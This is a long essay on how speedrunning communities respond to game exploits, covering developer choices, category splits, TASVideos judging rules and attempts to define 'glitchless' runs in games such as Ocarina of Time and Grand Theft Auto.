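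The programmers who remade *Ocarina of Time* in 2011 also wanted to remove its bugs, until colleagues who had played the original told them the bugs were fun. One of the programmers said in Nintendo's *The Idealized Borderline* that they kept as many as they could and "begrudgingly fixed" the rest. They had the original code and 13 years of players' discoveries to learn from, but the remake still had some new glitches (Locke, 2011, *Bugs Were Intentionally Preserved for 3DS*).

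The *Wind Waker* remake also shows that removing a known exploit can help very little. In the original, a glitch called super swimming lets Link cross the sea at enormous speed. Scully-Blaker recounts that runners tried it on a demo in shops before the remake came out, and one of them crashed the demo. The released version no longer had the glitch. Nintendo never explained why, so it is unclear whether the runners' visit led to its removal. But the remake also introduced item sliding, another way to reach enormous speed, which took runners through the barrier almost three years before anyone got past it in the original.

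Gears for Breakfast, a small studio, used a speedrunner to find exploits before release. In 2013 it gave an early version of its platform game *A Hat in Time* to Narcissa Wright, who had held several *Wind Waker* records. Runners are good testers because they do things ordinary players wouldn't think of. The studio fixed the bugs it learned about during development, but promised not to remove an exploit after release if it was useful to speedrunners and unlikely to spoil the game for anyone else. It would fix any exploit that an ordinary player might trigger by accident.

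A developer can also understand an exploit before release and still leave it in because they can't find a fix that doesn't affect the rest of the game. In *Quake III*, players could exceed the normal running speed by strafe jumping, which combines jumps with careful steering. In June 1999, during the game's development, its programmer John Carmack called this "an exploitable bug" and blocked it by forcing a quarter-second delay between jumps. He undid the change a few hours later because of its side effects, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Old News*. Another attempted fix had changed ordinary running in a way he disliked.

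### Too many combinations to check

The case against expecting designers to foresee exploits is that a game's parts can combine in too many ways. A game with 100 objects and abilities has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Each added on-or-off condition, such as whether an arrow is stuck in Link's hand, doubles the number of possible game states. A team could test every part on its own and still miss the arrow method, which needs several parts to interact.

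The Mario study only weakly supports this argument, because the rise in time-and-state errors may partly come from how the researchers sorted the glitches. *Super Mario 64* has about 75 times as many lines of code as *Super Mario Bros.* but only 3.6 times as many glitches on their list. This comparison isn't a fair test either, because the list includes only glitches that players found and recorded, and the games are written in different programming languages.

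Runners' experience with *The Wind Waker* is better evidence. They now have many ways to fill the game's memory, and what fails to load depends on how the free space is broken up. According to a technical explanation on the TASVideos forum, they have no good way to plan this except trial and error. These experts have emulators and years of practice, and they only have to predict the effects of an exploit they already know, while a designer in 2002 would have had to predict the exploit as well.

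But a designer who has a particular kind of flaw in mind can look for it directly, without having to find every bad combination. After runners had learned to push Link through gaps between walls, TrogWW wrote a script to help find setups for this. An improved version in 2024 led to many more such tricks, including one that skips the Light Arrows, a weapon the player normally needs near the end. Nintendo could in principle have written a similar script before release, if someone there had thought of this kind of flaw and considered it worth the effort.

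Designers can also limit what an exploit achieves without knowing how it works. The cap of 128 lives applies however the player earned them. *The Wind Waker* relies on the barrier to keep Link away from Ganon's Tower, so every way past it gives him access to the last dungeon. If the tower's entrance had also checked whether Link had restored the sword and assembled the Triforce, it would have stopped a player who used speed, arrows, a bomb or a sword slash to get past the barrier. A player who could change the game's memory could still have entered by altering the record of those tasks.

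## What do communities do when an exploit is found?

Speedrunners can change the rules for speedruns when they dislike an exploit, but they can't patch the game to remove it. A community can accept the exploit, ban it, or open a new category without it. It can also change where the timer stops, redefine what counts as finishing, or limit runners to certain versions of the game.

### Accepting and banning

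Communities accept most exploits without a decision, because their rules allow glitches by default. In January 2024 the runner Dannyb accidentally made a discovery that replaced the route in the busiest *Ocarina of Time* category. Runners had based the old route on the Ganondoor wrong warp since 2012. Scott traces the discovery to a 2017 video by Dannyb that gave other glitch hunters ideas. Runs in the category were soon well ahead of the old record pace.

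Sometimes an existing rule already covers a new trick. Another *Ocarina of Time* route, for the Wii U, saves a few seconds using a rubber band and a second controller. The rules allow the rubber band but not the second controller, so runners can't submit the route to the leaderboard. Zelda Dungeon's *Ocarina of Time Speedrun Gets a Route Refresh* reports heated arguments about this, and some people still use the route in casual runs.

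Runners of *Donkey Kong Bananza* voted to ban a technique when the game was about four weeks old. In August 2025 a YouTuber called Nicro showed that Donkey Kong can keep flying by chaining jumps off a chunk of ground (The A.V. Club's *New Donkey Kong Bananza Speedrun Exploit Lets You Straight Up Fly*). Nicro liked to press the buttons in triplets at 215 beats a minute, which is almost 11 presses a second. According to *Week #51* of The Gold Split, a speedrunning newsletter, the moderators called the vote within days, and players overwhelmingly chose a ban. They worried that the technique would injure people and shut out anyone who couldn't press buttons that fast. It could also let players fly straight to the end of many levels.

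The ban covers only a new main category, Any% (Restricted), and Any% (Unrestricted) still allows the technique. Restricted runs may also use something that is much more clearly a glitch, in which Donkey Kong drinks juice next to a rail and becomes fast enough to pass through walls and skip a boss. So these runners objected to what the technique would do to their wrists and to the competition, not to glitches as such. When the newsletter came out on 14 August, the moderators had not yet split the category.

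A community can also ban one way of performing a technique without banning the technique itself. In *Metroid Dread*, some runners use turbo, a function that presses a button rapidly for them. In 2023, the game's moderators banned using turbo to fire missiles in quick alternation on leaderboards where people with and without it compete. Anyone may still do this by hand. *Metroid Dread Leaderboard Governance Omnibus (2023-1)* (2023) explains that the staff did not want to ban turbo outright because some people need it to play at all. They also considered separate leaderboards.

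A community that bans an exploit must also decide what to do with older runs that used it. One option in the poll *Super Cock/Shuffle Glitch Explanation AND Discussion/Vote* was to let existing runs stand and ban the glitch only from then on. Another was to keep the glitch legal in two categories and ban it on the harder difficulties. Letting old runs stand is kind to the people who made them, but later runners have to beat times set with a trick they can't use.

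### Changing the timing or the version

Runners of the Game Boy Advance version of the fifth *Harry Potter* game can corrupt the save file. *Console and Emulator Boards Split* describes a vote whose options included ending the run when the player loads the corrupted file and banning save corruption in every category. The same community had been adding a time penalty to runs on emulators. It dropped the penalty and gave consoles and emulators separate leaderboards, so the moderators no longer had to estimate how much faster an emulator was.

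A community can also add a task that players must complete to finish a run. *Ocarina of Time* runners did this in one category by requiring players to defeat Ganon, so warping to the credits was no longer enough.

Requiring a particular version of a game can exclude an exploit because bugs often differ between versions. The *Ocarina of Time* rules on ZeldaSpeedRuns, for example, forbid emulator runners from using tricks that exist only in versions 1.0 and 1.1. *Minecraft* runners group their categories by version. Most runs in the 1.16 to 1.19 group use 1.16.1, where trading is more likely to yield the ender pearls that players need to reach the last boss.

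The choice of version can affect more than glitches. *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, an open-world crime game, has several versions with slightly different mission scripts. *Why the Japanese version of the game is vastly used* explains that runners prefer the Japanese version because its script affects which missions they can pass instantly. A German version lacks two missions, and completing everything in it does not count as 100% on the leaderboard.

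Version rules can also stop working for reasons outside a community's control. The moderators in *Rule and category changes* had required everyone to use the latest version of their game. They dropped this rule when the official servers closed and updates disappeared, and let runners state which version they had used.

### Why communities split categories

Many arguments about large exploits end with a new category. *Vice City* runners argued over duping, which lets a player complete one mission several times to raise a counter that the story depends on. In *Asset Glitch glitch hunt thread*, a player wrote that any% was now "kind of broken" and "effectively a joke category like OoT", meaning *Ocarina of Time*. Others agreed that runners needed a category without duping. Some advised anyone who wanted one to start running it, since moderators would add it once enough people had.

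Runners later found a much bigger exploit called Script Stack Underflow (SSU). Nick007J's *Technical-er Explanation of Script Stack Underflow (SSU)* explains that the game's script fetches a value from far outside its own area of memory and that, by "insane pure luck", players can control this value. By March 2020, the any% record was down to 8:35. *Vice City* now has separate any% categories with and without SSU, and the one without it preserves the older, longer run.

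The same thing happened with its sequel, *San Andreas*. In 2019 runners discovered an "arbitrary jump in script", or AJS, which can take the player from an early mission almost to the end. It cut the fastest run from nearly four hours to 25 minutes, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *New GTA*. The community moved the older competition to a category called Any% (No AJS), which remained the more popular of the two. In early 2026 runners found a similar jump in the original PC version, which cuts a run of almost three hours to about one, and they split that leaderboard within days.

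The moderator of another game in the series, *Liberty City Stories*, described such a split in *[2021.02.28] Leaderboard changes* (2021). Players had found a way to jump straight to the final credits, at first only in tool-assisted runs and soon afterwards by hand. The moderator created a new any% category for these runs and renamed the old one Any% (No AJS), keeping it as the main category.

That renaming makes a split attractive because every old run keeps its time and place, and its runner loses only the "any%" label. If the community had accepted the jump without a split, the old records would have stayed on the board, but nobody playing the old route could have beaten the new ones. If it had banned the jump, the people who had just discovered it would have had nowhere to submit their runs. With two categories, the community doesn't have to agree on which competition is better.

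Hemmingsen argues that the category with glitches is still the standard one. He compares restricted categories to butterfly in swimming, which takes great skill although everyone knows that freestyle is faster. The comparison is right about speed, but the runners of *Liberty City Stories* and *Donkey Kong Bananza* made the slower category the main one. Guinness World Records' entries also vary, even between two from March 2020. *Fastest completion of Grand Theft Auto* gives 3:52:07 for *San Andreas* and excludes AJS, while *Fastest Any% completion of Grand Theft Auto* gives 8:35 for *Vice City*, a time that presumably depends on SSU.

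### A list of glitches or a route

*Ocarina of Time* runners have had to decide exactly what a separate category should preserve. Their "No IM/WW" category was named for its bans on item manipulation (corrupting memory to put items into Link's inventory) and wrong warps. It also banned a way of skipping the cutscenes that normally play when a beam of blue light carries Link out of a dungeon. The name didn't indicate this third ban, and some runners found the rule ambiguous.

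*Difference between No IM/WW and No IM/WW (new)* describes a community vote in which about 47% wanted to allow the cutscene skips and 53% did not. Because the vote was so close, the moderators decided to have two categories. A new "No IM/WW" would ban only the glitches in its name, even if players later found others. The existing category would get a new name, and its moderators would probably ban any future trick that changed the route they wanted to keep.

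They called it GSR, for Ganondorf Source Requirement. Its rules list things the runner must do before defeating Ganon, such as collecting two medallions, learning Zelda's Lullaby and getting the light arrows. Every item and song in the run must also come from one of its natural sources. This last rule covers both known and new ways of using glitches to get items, so the moderators don't have to add each new glitch to a list.

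Neither approach is clearly better. Banning two named glitches makes a category predictable, but the next discovery may wreck its route. Protecting a route reduces that risk, but runners then depend on moderators to judge which discoveries change the route too much.

### What splitting costs

The most obvious drawback of splitting a category is that runners of the same game stop competing with each other. This matters more for a less popular game, because a world record means less if only a handful of people have tried for it. Speedrun.com listed 1,902 players for *Ocarina of Time* beside the thread about GSR, and 69 for *Liberty City Stories* beside that game's announcement. The *Liberty City Stories* community split its any% runs by whether they used AJS, then split the AJS category by whether runners used an emulator. The player counts do not show whether anyone stopped running because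 of a split.

Communities do not always create a separate category for runs that avoid an exploit. A 2014 remaster of *San Andreas* has an any% category, where the AJS exploit allows times of about 15 minutes, but no category that excludes it. When someone asked where to submit slower runs without the exploit, the answer in *San andras any% question* was that they could go on the any% board, but that moderators would not add categories nobody runs. This policy avoids empty leaderboards but makes it harder for a new category to attract its first runners.

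Leaderboards can multiply quickly when a site creates one for each combination of settings. In one absurd case, The Gold Split found a game on Speedrun.com with three categories, no runs, and 11,943,936 leaderboards.

Category names also become confusing. For a while, *Ocarina of Time* had two categories with almost the same name, and a player had to ask what the difference was. The *Liberty City Stories* moderator admitted that "No AJS" should probably also mention arbitrary code execution, which is technically possible in that game, but left it out to avoid confusing people more.

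Each new category also needs its own rules. For AJS runs in *Liberty City Stories*, the moderator had to specify which credits count, when the timer stops and which setting emulator users must show after the run. With that setting off, the emulator can keep running after some faulty instructions that would crash a real console. In 2023 the game's moderators published their biggest overhaul of the rules, and soon had to issue what *[2023.05.01] Leaderboard changes* (2023) calls a "hotfix". The hotfix required runners to restart the whole game after certain failed attempts, because some effects of one attempt could carry over into the next.

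### Votes and moderators

Communities on Speedrun.com make these decisions in different ways. The *Donkey Kong Bananza* and *Ocarina of Time* moderators held votes among players. For *Metroid Dread*, only the staff voted. The announcement for *Liberty City Stories* reads as one moderator's decision, although others may have discussed it first. The *Harry Potter* runners extended their split between consoles and emulators to two more leaderboards without a vote, because nobody in the discussion had objected.

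Communities also vary widely in how long they take to decide. *Donkey Kong Bananza* runners went from discovery to a vote in days. The *Metroid Dread* staff debated turbo for months, found the votes close, and set the ban to begin on 16 June 2023. In the same announcement, they gave a technique called Pre-Skew its own any% leaderboard, after reviewing runs submitted since March. Waiting let them see how people used Pre-Skew before writing a rule, but some of the submitted runs then had to move to another leaderboard.

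Moderators can also reverse a quick decision. In *Super Mario Bros.*, some runners want to swap between a keyboard and a controller during a run, because each makes different parts easier. Kotaku reports that the game's moderators voted eight to one in October 2025 to allow this under certain conditions. Niftski then swapped devices to match the best tool-assisted times in individual levels, and the moderators cited his progress as a reason to reconsider. In February 2026 they voted 14 to two for a ban.

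Nine people voted the first time and 16 the second, so the change may be partly due to different voters. But by February the moderators could also see how useful swapping was, which they'd had to guess in October. Waiting for such evidence has a drawback, because everyone then knows whose runs a ban will hurt. Niftski accused another runner of conspiring against him.

Permissions can also last. In November 2021 *Minecraft* moderators began allowing outside programs that help runners locate the stronghold, an underground building they must find to reach the last boss. Runners throw an object that flies towards the stronghold and measure its direction from two places, and the program calculates the location from those measurements. Players were still using these calculators in 2026.

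### The judges at TASVideos

TASVideos has one set of rules and one group of judges for every game it covers. Some people wondered why the site didn't let each game's community decide, as Speedrun.com does, and a judge answered them in a note about a run that used a cheat code to go straight to the last boss. The judge described Speedrun.com as a platform for communities, whereas TASVideos applies its own standards to what it publishes. Viewers still have some say. They had voted 21 to six against the run, with one undecided, which the judge took as ruling it out of the section for entertaining runs.

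On TASVideos, reviewers may help a judge check a run, and the judge publishes the reasons for the decision. Senior judges change the rules after collecting feedback. The site describes judging as "a trial that should be reproducible regardless of participants", but also tells judges not to enforce rules blindly when a case exposes a flaw. These aims conflict whenever a run is unlike any the site has judged before.

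FinalFighter found a glitch in *Mega Man* in January 2011, but only realized what it could do after reading about code execution in *Super Mario Bros. 3* on 29 April 2014. Two weeks later, he and his partner pirohiko had a run that jumped from an icy level straight to the credits. The run already on the site took 12 minutes and many viewers loved it, so they did not want the new one to replace it.

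Nach, who judged the submission, joked that any verdict would make someone furious. He accepted the run and gave it a separate branch, the site's term for a category of published runs (TASVideos (2014)). He thought the game could support three branches, one for finishing as fast as possible and two for completing all the levels, with or without an item that causes most of the glitches.

Members quickly found problems. Nach had counted the 12-minute run as one that completes all the levels, but it skips two stages and half of another. He had also accepted the new run as a "low completion" run, a label several people thought misleading. The senior judge, Mothrayas, removed that label. The site's owner, adelikat, wanted to go further by replacing the 12-minute run with the new one and bringing back an older run that finishes every stage. Experienced people working from the same rules disagreed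 about how to classify the new run and which run it should replace.

On TASVideos, a faster run has usually replaced a slower one with the same goal. That can remove a style of play from the site's current list. In *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening DX*, judges decided that a run of about 28 minutes, which leaves the normal boundaries of the map, should not have a branch separate from the previous run, which took just over an hour. A forum member later complained that the site had five runs of the game and none that played it in full.

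In the rules it used before November 2021, TASVideos promised never to unpublish a run because of a later rule, but such a run set no precedent for new submissions. The current rules apply to a new run even if the run it replaces broke them, and they allow a slower run to replace a faster one that relied on a known emulator bug.

### Classes and major skips

TASVideos now sorts runs into classes. The Standard class is for speed records with common and objective goals, such as any% and full completion. The Alternative class is for more unusual goals, including playarounds, which are made to entertain rather than for speed. Events is for runs made for live shows, and Playground is for good work that the site will not formally publish.

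Before August 2021, TASVideos sorted runs into tiers based partly on how entertaining they were. The lowest tier, the Vault, accepted technically good runs that viewers found boring, but only if they had a standard goal (TASVideos). A run that avoided a huge skip did not have a standard goal, so it had to be entertaining to be accepted, while an any% run that used the skip could get in on speed alone.

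Members discussed changing this in *Wading in blind*. One argued that "low glitch" was hard to define objectively, but that the site could accept such runs if they only had to avoid a major skip. The TASVideos history page records that change and several others.

| Date | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| 14 August 2021 | Classes replace tiers, and a run's game and goal decide its class |
| 1 October 2021 | Avoiding a major skip becomes a standard goal |
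| 27 November 2021 | The staff replace the whole rules page with a simpler one |
| 9 September 2022 | Runs may start from an existing save file in the Standard class |
| 20 April 2023 | Playarounds no longer have to finish the game |
| 8 August 2023 | Glitchless becomes a standard goal |

In *Movie Rules Rewrite Project*, a request for feedback, site administrator Samsara called the old rules page "an absolute mess" that was long, wordy and complicated. According to the new page, players don't need to memorise it, since most submissions will meet the requirements anyway, and judges should use it mainly for difficult cases.

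Most of the later changes widened what the Standard class accepts, so TASVideos has moved somewhat closer to the Speedrun.com communities' practice of keeping runs with and without a large exploit side by side. It still limits how many branches a game can have. The rules from late 2021 allowed each game one Standard branch that avoided the major skip, or every major skip if there were several.

Arbitrary code execution remains the most tightly controlled technique. The Standard class still allows it only in any% runs, where TASVideos asks for the fastest completion by all available means. It would make little sense for the other common goals. A player who controls the game's memory could mark every item as collected, which would defeat the purpose of full completion, and jumping to the credits would defeat the purpose of a run that avoids major skips. Players who want to use code execution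 more playfully can make a playaround for the Alternative class.

The history page has no entry for this limit, but the rules before the rewrite already banned code execution in full-completion runs, so at least that part predates November 2021.

A major skip is harder to define. The current rules call it "an unintended skip of otherwise unavoidable gameplay" and leave the details to each game. Read literally, this would include passing through one locked door. In *Definition of "Major skip glitch" movie class*, a member proposed reserving the label for elaborate glitches that skip most of a game, because heavy glitching was already traditional while major skips were still somewhat exceptional. On that view, the boundary depends partly on what players are used to and could move as large skips become ordinary.

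Speed Demos Archive had a similar problem in 2015 with its *Ocarina of Time* category for runs without "large-skip glitches". The category banned Reverse Bottle Adventure, a trick that writes items into Link's inventory, but allowed the Door of Time Skip. A forum member asked why the rules should treat the two differently when a player could go back and do the early dungeons after either one. Another, Eternalspirit, suggested banning every technique that breaks the game's intended order. Apasher (2015) replied that this would be too extreme.

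## Can "no glitches" be turned into a rule?

A community that bans every glitch has to agree on what a glitch is, though it avoids arguing about which skips are too large. *Ocarina of Time* runners have been trying to agree on this since at least 2013. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *all dungeons and glitchless added to ocarina of time leaderboards* says that solid rules were "incredibly difficult" to come up with. The leaderboard's staff borrowed a set that Japanese players had already been using for some time.

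An archived copy of the rules on ZeldaSpeedRuns lists 16 allowed techniques and 30 banned ones instead of defining a glitch. According to the page, there is a "gray area", and a group of players voted on the rules. For techniques on neither list, runners have only a rough guide: "If something questionable is not explicitly listed as allowed, it's probably banned."

### Techniques and results

Most of the 30 bans are technique rules, which forbid a way of acting. For example, the ban on the superslide applies wherever a runner does it, even if it saves no time. At least six are result rules, which forbid an outcome however the runner achieves it. Three of these apply while Link is a child, before he becomes an adult in the second half of the game. He may not cross the Haunted Wasteland desert, free the captured carpenters, or get an item called the Gold Scale. The other three forbid getting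 the Shadow Temple's big key without a certain fire spell, getting the Zora Tunic without blue fire, and skipping the trials in Ganon's Castle.

A few bans combine the two, such as the one on dying on a switch to avoid pushing a block.

Like the source requirement in the GSR category, a result rule covers methods that nobody has found yet. But it can disqualify a runner who used no glitch, and a technique rule can allow a result that most runners think should be impossible. *Ocarina of Time* runners faced this problem, probably in 2017, when a glitch hunter called Rosewater discovered Gate Skip.

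### Gate Skip

A large gate blocks the way from the Gerudo Fortress, a bandit stronghold, to the desert and one of the game's dungeons. Rosewater found a way for Link to get over it as a child, saving four to five minutes. Kotaku explains that a bomb launches Link off a high platform, and a mid-air sword swing then carries him over the gate. Players first thought only a TAS could do this, because many of the button presses must land on the exact frame, but Dannyb, who held the glitchless record at the time, later did it by hand.

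Neither step was a glitch under the rules. The archived list allows both "damage boosting", which means using the force of a hit or an explosion to travel further, and sword swings that extend a jump. Many runners still worried that the trick changed the run as drastically as a glitch would. Dannyb said that most people didn't consider damage boosting a glitch, but some disliked what it did to the category. Another worry was that a runner who couldn't do one very hard trick would be minutes behind.

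Makai, a Swedish runner in second place on the leaderboard, wanted two categories. He told Kotaku that Japanese players define a glitch by both the technique and the result, while Western players define it by the technique alone. He thought people had created the glitchless category to focus on movement, not hard tricks.

Makai's contrast is slightly too simple. The archived list on ZeldaSpeedRuns, a Western site, has several result rules, and its ban on crossing the Haunted Wasteland as a child seems to make Gate Skip useless. The list's Japanese origin may explain these rules. The category's Japanese name means roughly "bug-restricted all dungeons", so it probably described what players had to complete as well as what they had to avoid.

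The two sides also disagreed about the phrase "out of bounds". Those who wanted a run about movement took it to mean "anywhere Link was never intended to be", while those who liked large skips took it to mean areas beyond the normal limits of the map. Anyone can check the second definition against the map, but the first depends on what the designers intended, and it would apply to child Link if he had merely walked somewhere too early.

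The community ended up with two categories. *Zelda Runners Sequence Break* (Crombie, 2018) listed Dannyb first in Glitchless Unrestricted and second in Glitchless. Dannyb had at first feared the argument would break up the community, but came to think both categories would make more sense with their own rules.

### What a technique-only rule lets through

By 2023, the category that judged only techniques was called Glitchless Any%. Its rules sum up the principle as "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends." A runner may skip any part of the game, however important, by any method not on the list of banned techniques.

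SwordlessLink's TAS under these rules (*Submission #8036*, 2023) takes 2:03:41.93. Link climbs Death Mountain by standing on the boundary of the level, where the game treats part of a wall as floor, and hopping sideways to the top. He gets into the Shadow Temple without the fire spell by using bombs to reach the level boundary and jumping past the trigger that loads the temple's door. Later he skips the trials in Ganon's Castle by touching a small exposed part of the trigger for the main tower, just below the barrier that should keep him out. SwordlessLink describes that trigger as a developer oversight that Link can touch without any glitch.

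The archived list forbids all three shortcuts, since it bans stepping onto the outer wall of an area, entering the Shadow Temple early and skipping the trials. The game had not changed, but runners had stopped counting these results as glitches.

A different shortcut in the Shadow Temple remains illegal. In version 1.0 of the game, a player can drop a bomb on the boss, Bongo Bongo, from the room above, which skips the scene at the start of the fight. Dannyb worked out that the boss appears so far below Link that the game doesn't run the boss's update routine. The areas where it can take damage therefore stay at the coordinates 0, 0, 0, where the bomb can hit them. The rules ban taking advantage of objects that have not updated since they loaded. Nobody could see this on the screen, so a runner needs to know how the game's code works to tell this trick from the legal ones.

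The judge of the TAS, who was new to the game, asked on TASVideos whether a glitch was defined anywhere. Patashu answered that the list itself was arbitrary, but that "after that all consequences logically follow". Another member, Slowking, disagreed. He thought hopping sideways past the Door of Time was less of a glitch than some of the jumps runners may use, yet it wasn't allowed. He also asked why runners may skip one cutscene by falling off the map but not another by dying.

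Slowking's best example is the power crouch stab, which both of these rulesets allow and which SwordlessLink uses on every boss. If Link crouches and stabs, the stab does as much damage as his last sword attack, so a quick jab can hit as hard as a slow leaping slash. According to Eumeus14 (2025), in *Submission #9546*, this happens in the Japanese version of *Majora's Mask*, the next Zelda game, because the developers never gave the stab its own damage value, so the game uses the value left over from the last attack. Nintendo fixed this in the American and European versions. SwordlessLink replied that the stab is natural play that people run into by accident. That is true, but players run into many glitches by accident, including some that these rules ban.

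The technique-only list also contains some rules about results. It forbids "dying to achieve anything other than a deathwarp", although the player might do exactly the same thing to get a deathwarp. It also bans unloading an object "which clearly should be loaded" and keeping a switch pressed "longer than it should" be, and both bans depend on what the designers intended. According to their own text, the rules follow their principle only as far as common sense allows.

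### Two definitions, 83 minutes apart

SwordlessLink then made a second TAS, for a stricter category called Glitchless All Main Quests. It takes 3:26:38.63, almost 83 minutes longer. The two runs are easy to compare because the same person made them a few months apart, on the same version of the game, and they are identical until Link enters the first dungeon. The best live times in early 2023 were 2:12:14 and 3:36:05, a gap of about the same size.

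The wording of the glitch rules explains only part of the gap, because the second category also requires players to complete more of the game. In *Submission #8267*, SwordlessLink (2023) quotes a list of goals that includes beating the bosses of all eight main dungeons, freeing the carpenters and dispelling the trials, each at the intended age. In the shorter run, Link finishes only two of the five adult temples and enters a third just to get a bow.

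The second category also bans more techniques, including three that SwordlessLink uses often in the shorter run. One of these is the hover boost, in which Link puts on hovering boots just after an explosion to keep the speed it gives him. Nobody seems to have done a run that combines one category's techniques with the other's goals, so it isn't possible to say how much of the 83 minutes is due to each.

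The archived rules contain no list of required quests, yet the best live time under them, 3:35:29, is within a minute of the 2023 record for All Main Quests. Their result rules may have forced runners through nearly all of the story, or players may have understood that they should finish every dungeon, as the Japanese name suggests. Either way, a list of required goals is easier to apply than a ban on each way of skipping them. A moderator can check whether Link freed the carpenters without deciding whether some new way of avoiding them is a glitch.

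All Main Quests still requires judgement about which techniques to allow. For example, runners may use Link's brief immunity after a hit to avoid further damage "unless you skip a puzzle". The category's rules describe it only as an experience that "feels like a glitchless category".

### What happens to tricks that nobody listed

Players eventually find tricks that a list doesn't mention, so communities need a default. Under the archived *Ocarina of Time* rules, such tricks are "probably" banned. Glitchless + Ground Jumps, a racing ruleset for the *Ocarina of Time* randomizer, which shuffles the locations of the game's items, has the opposite default. Players may assume that anything unlisted is legal unless it breaks an explicit ban. The OoT Randomizer Wiki gives the aim as "banning only by technique - regardless of the consequences".

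Despite its name, the ruleset allows the ground jump, which is a glitch, as the wiki states. Players may use it because it does much the same as a legal technique, the recoil jump, and is far easier. In a recoil jump, Link blocks a hit in mid-air, which lets him grab a ledge after a backflip. Banning the ground jump would have given an advantage to the few people who could do the recoil jump.

Several of the same techniques change status from one set of *Ocarina of Time* rules to another.

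| Technique | ZeldaSpeedRuns, archived | Glitchless Any%, 2023 | All Main Quests, 2023 | Glitchless + Ground Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage boosting | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Power crouch stab | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hover boost | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Going out of bounds | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Switching weapons to skip the owl's speeches | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
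| Opening underwater chests in iron boots | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Swimming sideways in iron boots | Not listed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Ground jump | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed |

Two of these rulesets are meant to judge techniques alone, yet they treat swimming in iron boots differently. So a community that decides to ignore results still has to decide which techniques are glitches.

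The randomizer's main ruleset, called Standard, is barely based on what counts as a glitch. OoT Randomizer Wiki's *Racing Rules* describes its aim as balancing the experience and following the will of the players. Standard bans damage boosting even though it isn't a glitch, and allows a glitch called flame storage.

The older *Majora's Mask* rules, on ZeldaSpeedRuns, have 24 bans and a warning that anything questionable is probably illegal. By February 2025, the community had voted for rules that instead try to name every banned technique, which took 59 entries. Runners can now look up whether a trick is legal before they spend months practising it, but a newly discovered glitch is presumably legal until someone adds it to the list of bans.

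Even a complete list of bans needs interpretation. One of the 59 bans covers the Z-slide, in which Link keeps his speed and direction when the player presses the Z button at the right moment. Eumeus14 points out that this technically happens every time the player presses or releases the button. Read literally, the ban would make the game almost unplayable, so Eumeus14 only avoided doing Z-slides several times in a row at the same speed. That seems sensible, but another runner could choose a different limit.

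Runners of the original *Legend of Zelda* have a glitchless category that bans only a few kinds of glitch. Players may not pass through walls, open locked doors without a key, use wrong warps, or keep a piece of meat after feeding it to a hungry guard. Nearly all other known glitches are legal, and the community considers new ones as people find them. In one legal glitch, an enemy's boomerang returns to an item on the floor and turns it into a bomb. The rules allow this because it makes bombs more common without opening a new route, so the moderators are judging glitches by their results. They concede that "Limited Sequence Breaks" would be a more accurate name than "glitchless".

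Some communities look for evidence of what the developers wanted. In the remake *Majora's Mask 3D*, Link can use a bomb jump to cross a fence while transformed into a large rock-eating creature. A player explained in *One cycle possible for glitchless?* that the developers had partly fixed this trick, and that runners banned what was left because the developers evidently wanted it gone. By that reasoning, the power crouch stab should be banned too.

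A list of bans can also show runners where the gaps are. The rules for restricted runs of *Prince of Persia: The Lost Crown*, which toca last updated in March 2024, therefore let moderators reject a run that takes advantage of the list to go "against the spirit of the category". This protects the category from a clever reading of its rules, but a runner can't tell in advance what the clause covers. Some entries are also provisional. The corner slide, for instance, is legal until someone proves it can be abused.

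Another way to deal with new tricks is to number each version of the rules, so everyone knows which ones a run followed. *Glitchless Ruleset Changelog + Discussion* does this for the action game *Bastion*, and it requires three people to run the game under the same new rules before a change becomes official.

### The search for a principle

Ricksand thinks lists based on votes are arbitrary, and in his 2021 article he looks for a principle to replace them. His main question is whether glitchless runs should allow unintended uses of mechanics that work properly. Deathwarps and bomb jumps are good tests because *Ocarina of Time* runners accept both. A principle should also explain why speedrunners reject cheat codes, which the programmers put in the game on purpose.

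He begins with Scully-Blaker, who divides speedruns into two kinds. In a finesse run, the player behaves like an extreme version of the designers' ideal player and uses no "game-breaking" glitches. Scully-Blaker's example is Andrew Gardikis's 2011 run of *Super Mario Bros.* in 4:58. In a deconstructive run, the player uses glitches to break the game's intended sequence. An example is FunilaSM64's *Super Mario 64* run from the same year, which finishes in 6:41 without collecting any of the 70 stars a player normally needs.

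A run with deathwarps is neither kind. Ricksand argues that it can't be a finesse run, because an ideal player would never die on purpose, and that it can't be the other kind, because dying is not a glitch. The same goes for a run that uses jumps with a live bomb. He also asks how much of the game an ideal player would complete, since running past enemies is allowed but hardly ideal.

These are fair objections to using the two kinds of run as rules, but Scully-Blaker wanted to describe what speedruns do to a game's story and space, not to judge which runs are valid. Cheat codes are a harder problem for him because he excludes them from speedrunning by definition, yet his explicit rules permit them just as they permit the Door of Time Skip.

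Ricksand next tries three theories from the philosophy of sport. Formalists hold that a sport is only its formal rules, so anyone who breaks them is no longer playing it. If a game's rules are its code, anything the code allows is legal, including glitches and cheat codes. The theory is little help in writing a glitchless rule, because it makes a bomb jump and walking through a wall equally legal.

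Conventionalists add the customs that players share. On their view, a community can allow deathwarps and forbid cheat codes simply by agreeing to. Conventionalism best describes what speedrunners do, but Ricksand objects that it gives nobody a reason to prefer one custom to another. The same run could be a world record one year and illegal the next, depending only on what people had agreed.

Interpretivists judge a sport's rules by the purpose behind the sport. They can easily reject a code for invincibility, because it removes the challenge. But the best interpretation of *Ocarina of Time* is that players should avoid death and that explosions are a punishment, so the theory would also ban deathwarps and bomb jumps, which use death and explosions to travel. Few games, if any, have finishing as fast as possible as their purpose. If speedrunners reply that they are playing a different game,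 they have to make up its rules, which leads back to conventionalism.

Ricksand also compares deathwarps to strategic fouls, such as a basketball player fouling on purpose because the penalty is worth it. A runner who deathwarps expects the game to register the death and send Link back, while a runner who slips through a wall relies on the game failing to detect it. Many unintended uses carry no penalty, such as jumping to a ledge that the designers thought was out of reach, so this appealing comparison does not fully separate unintended uses from glitches.

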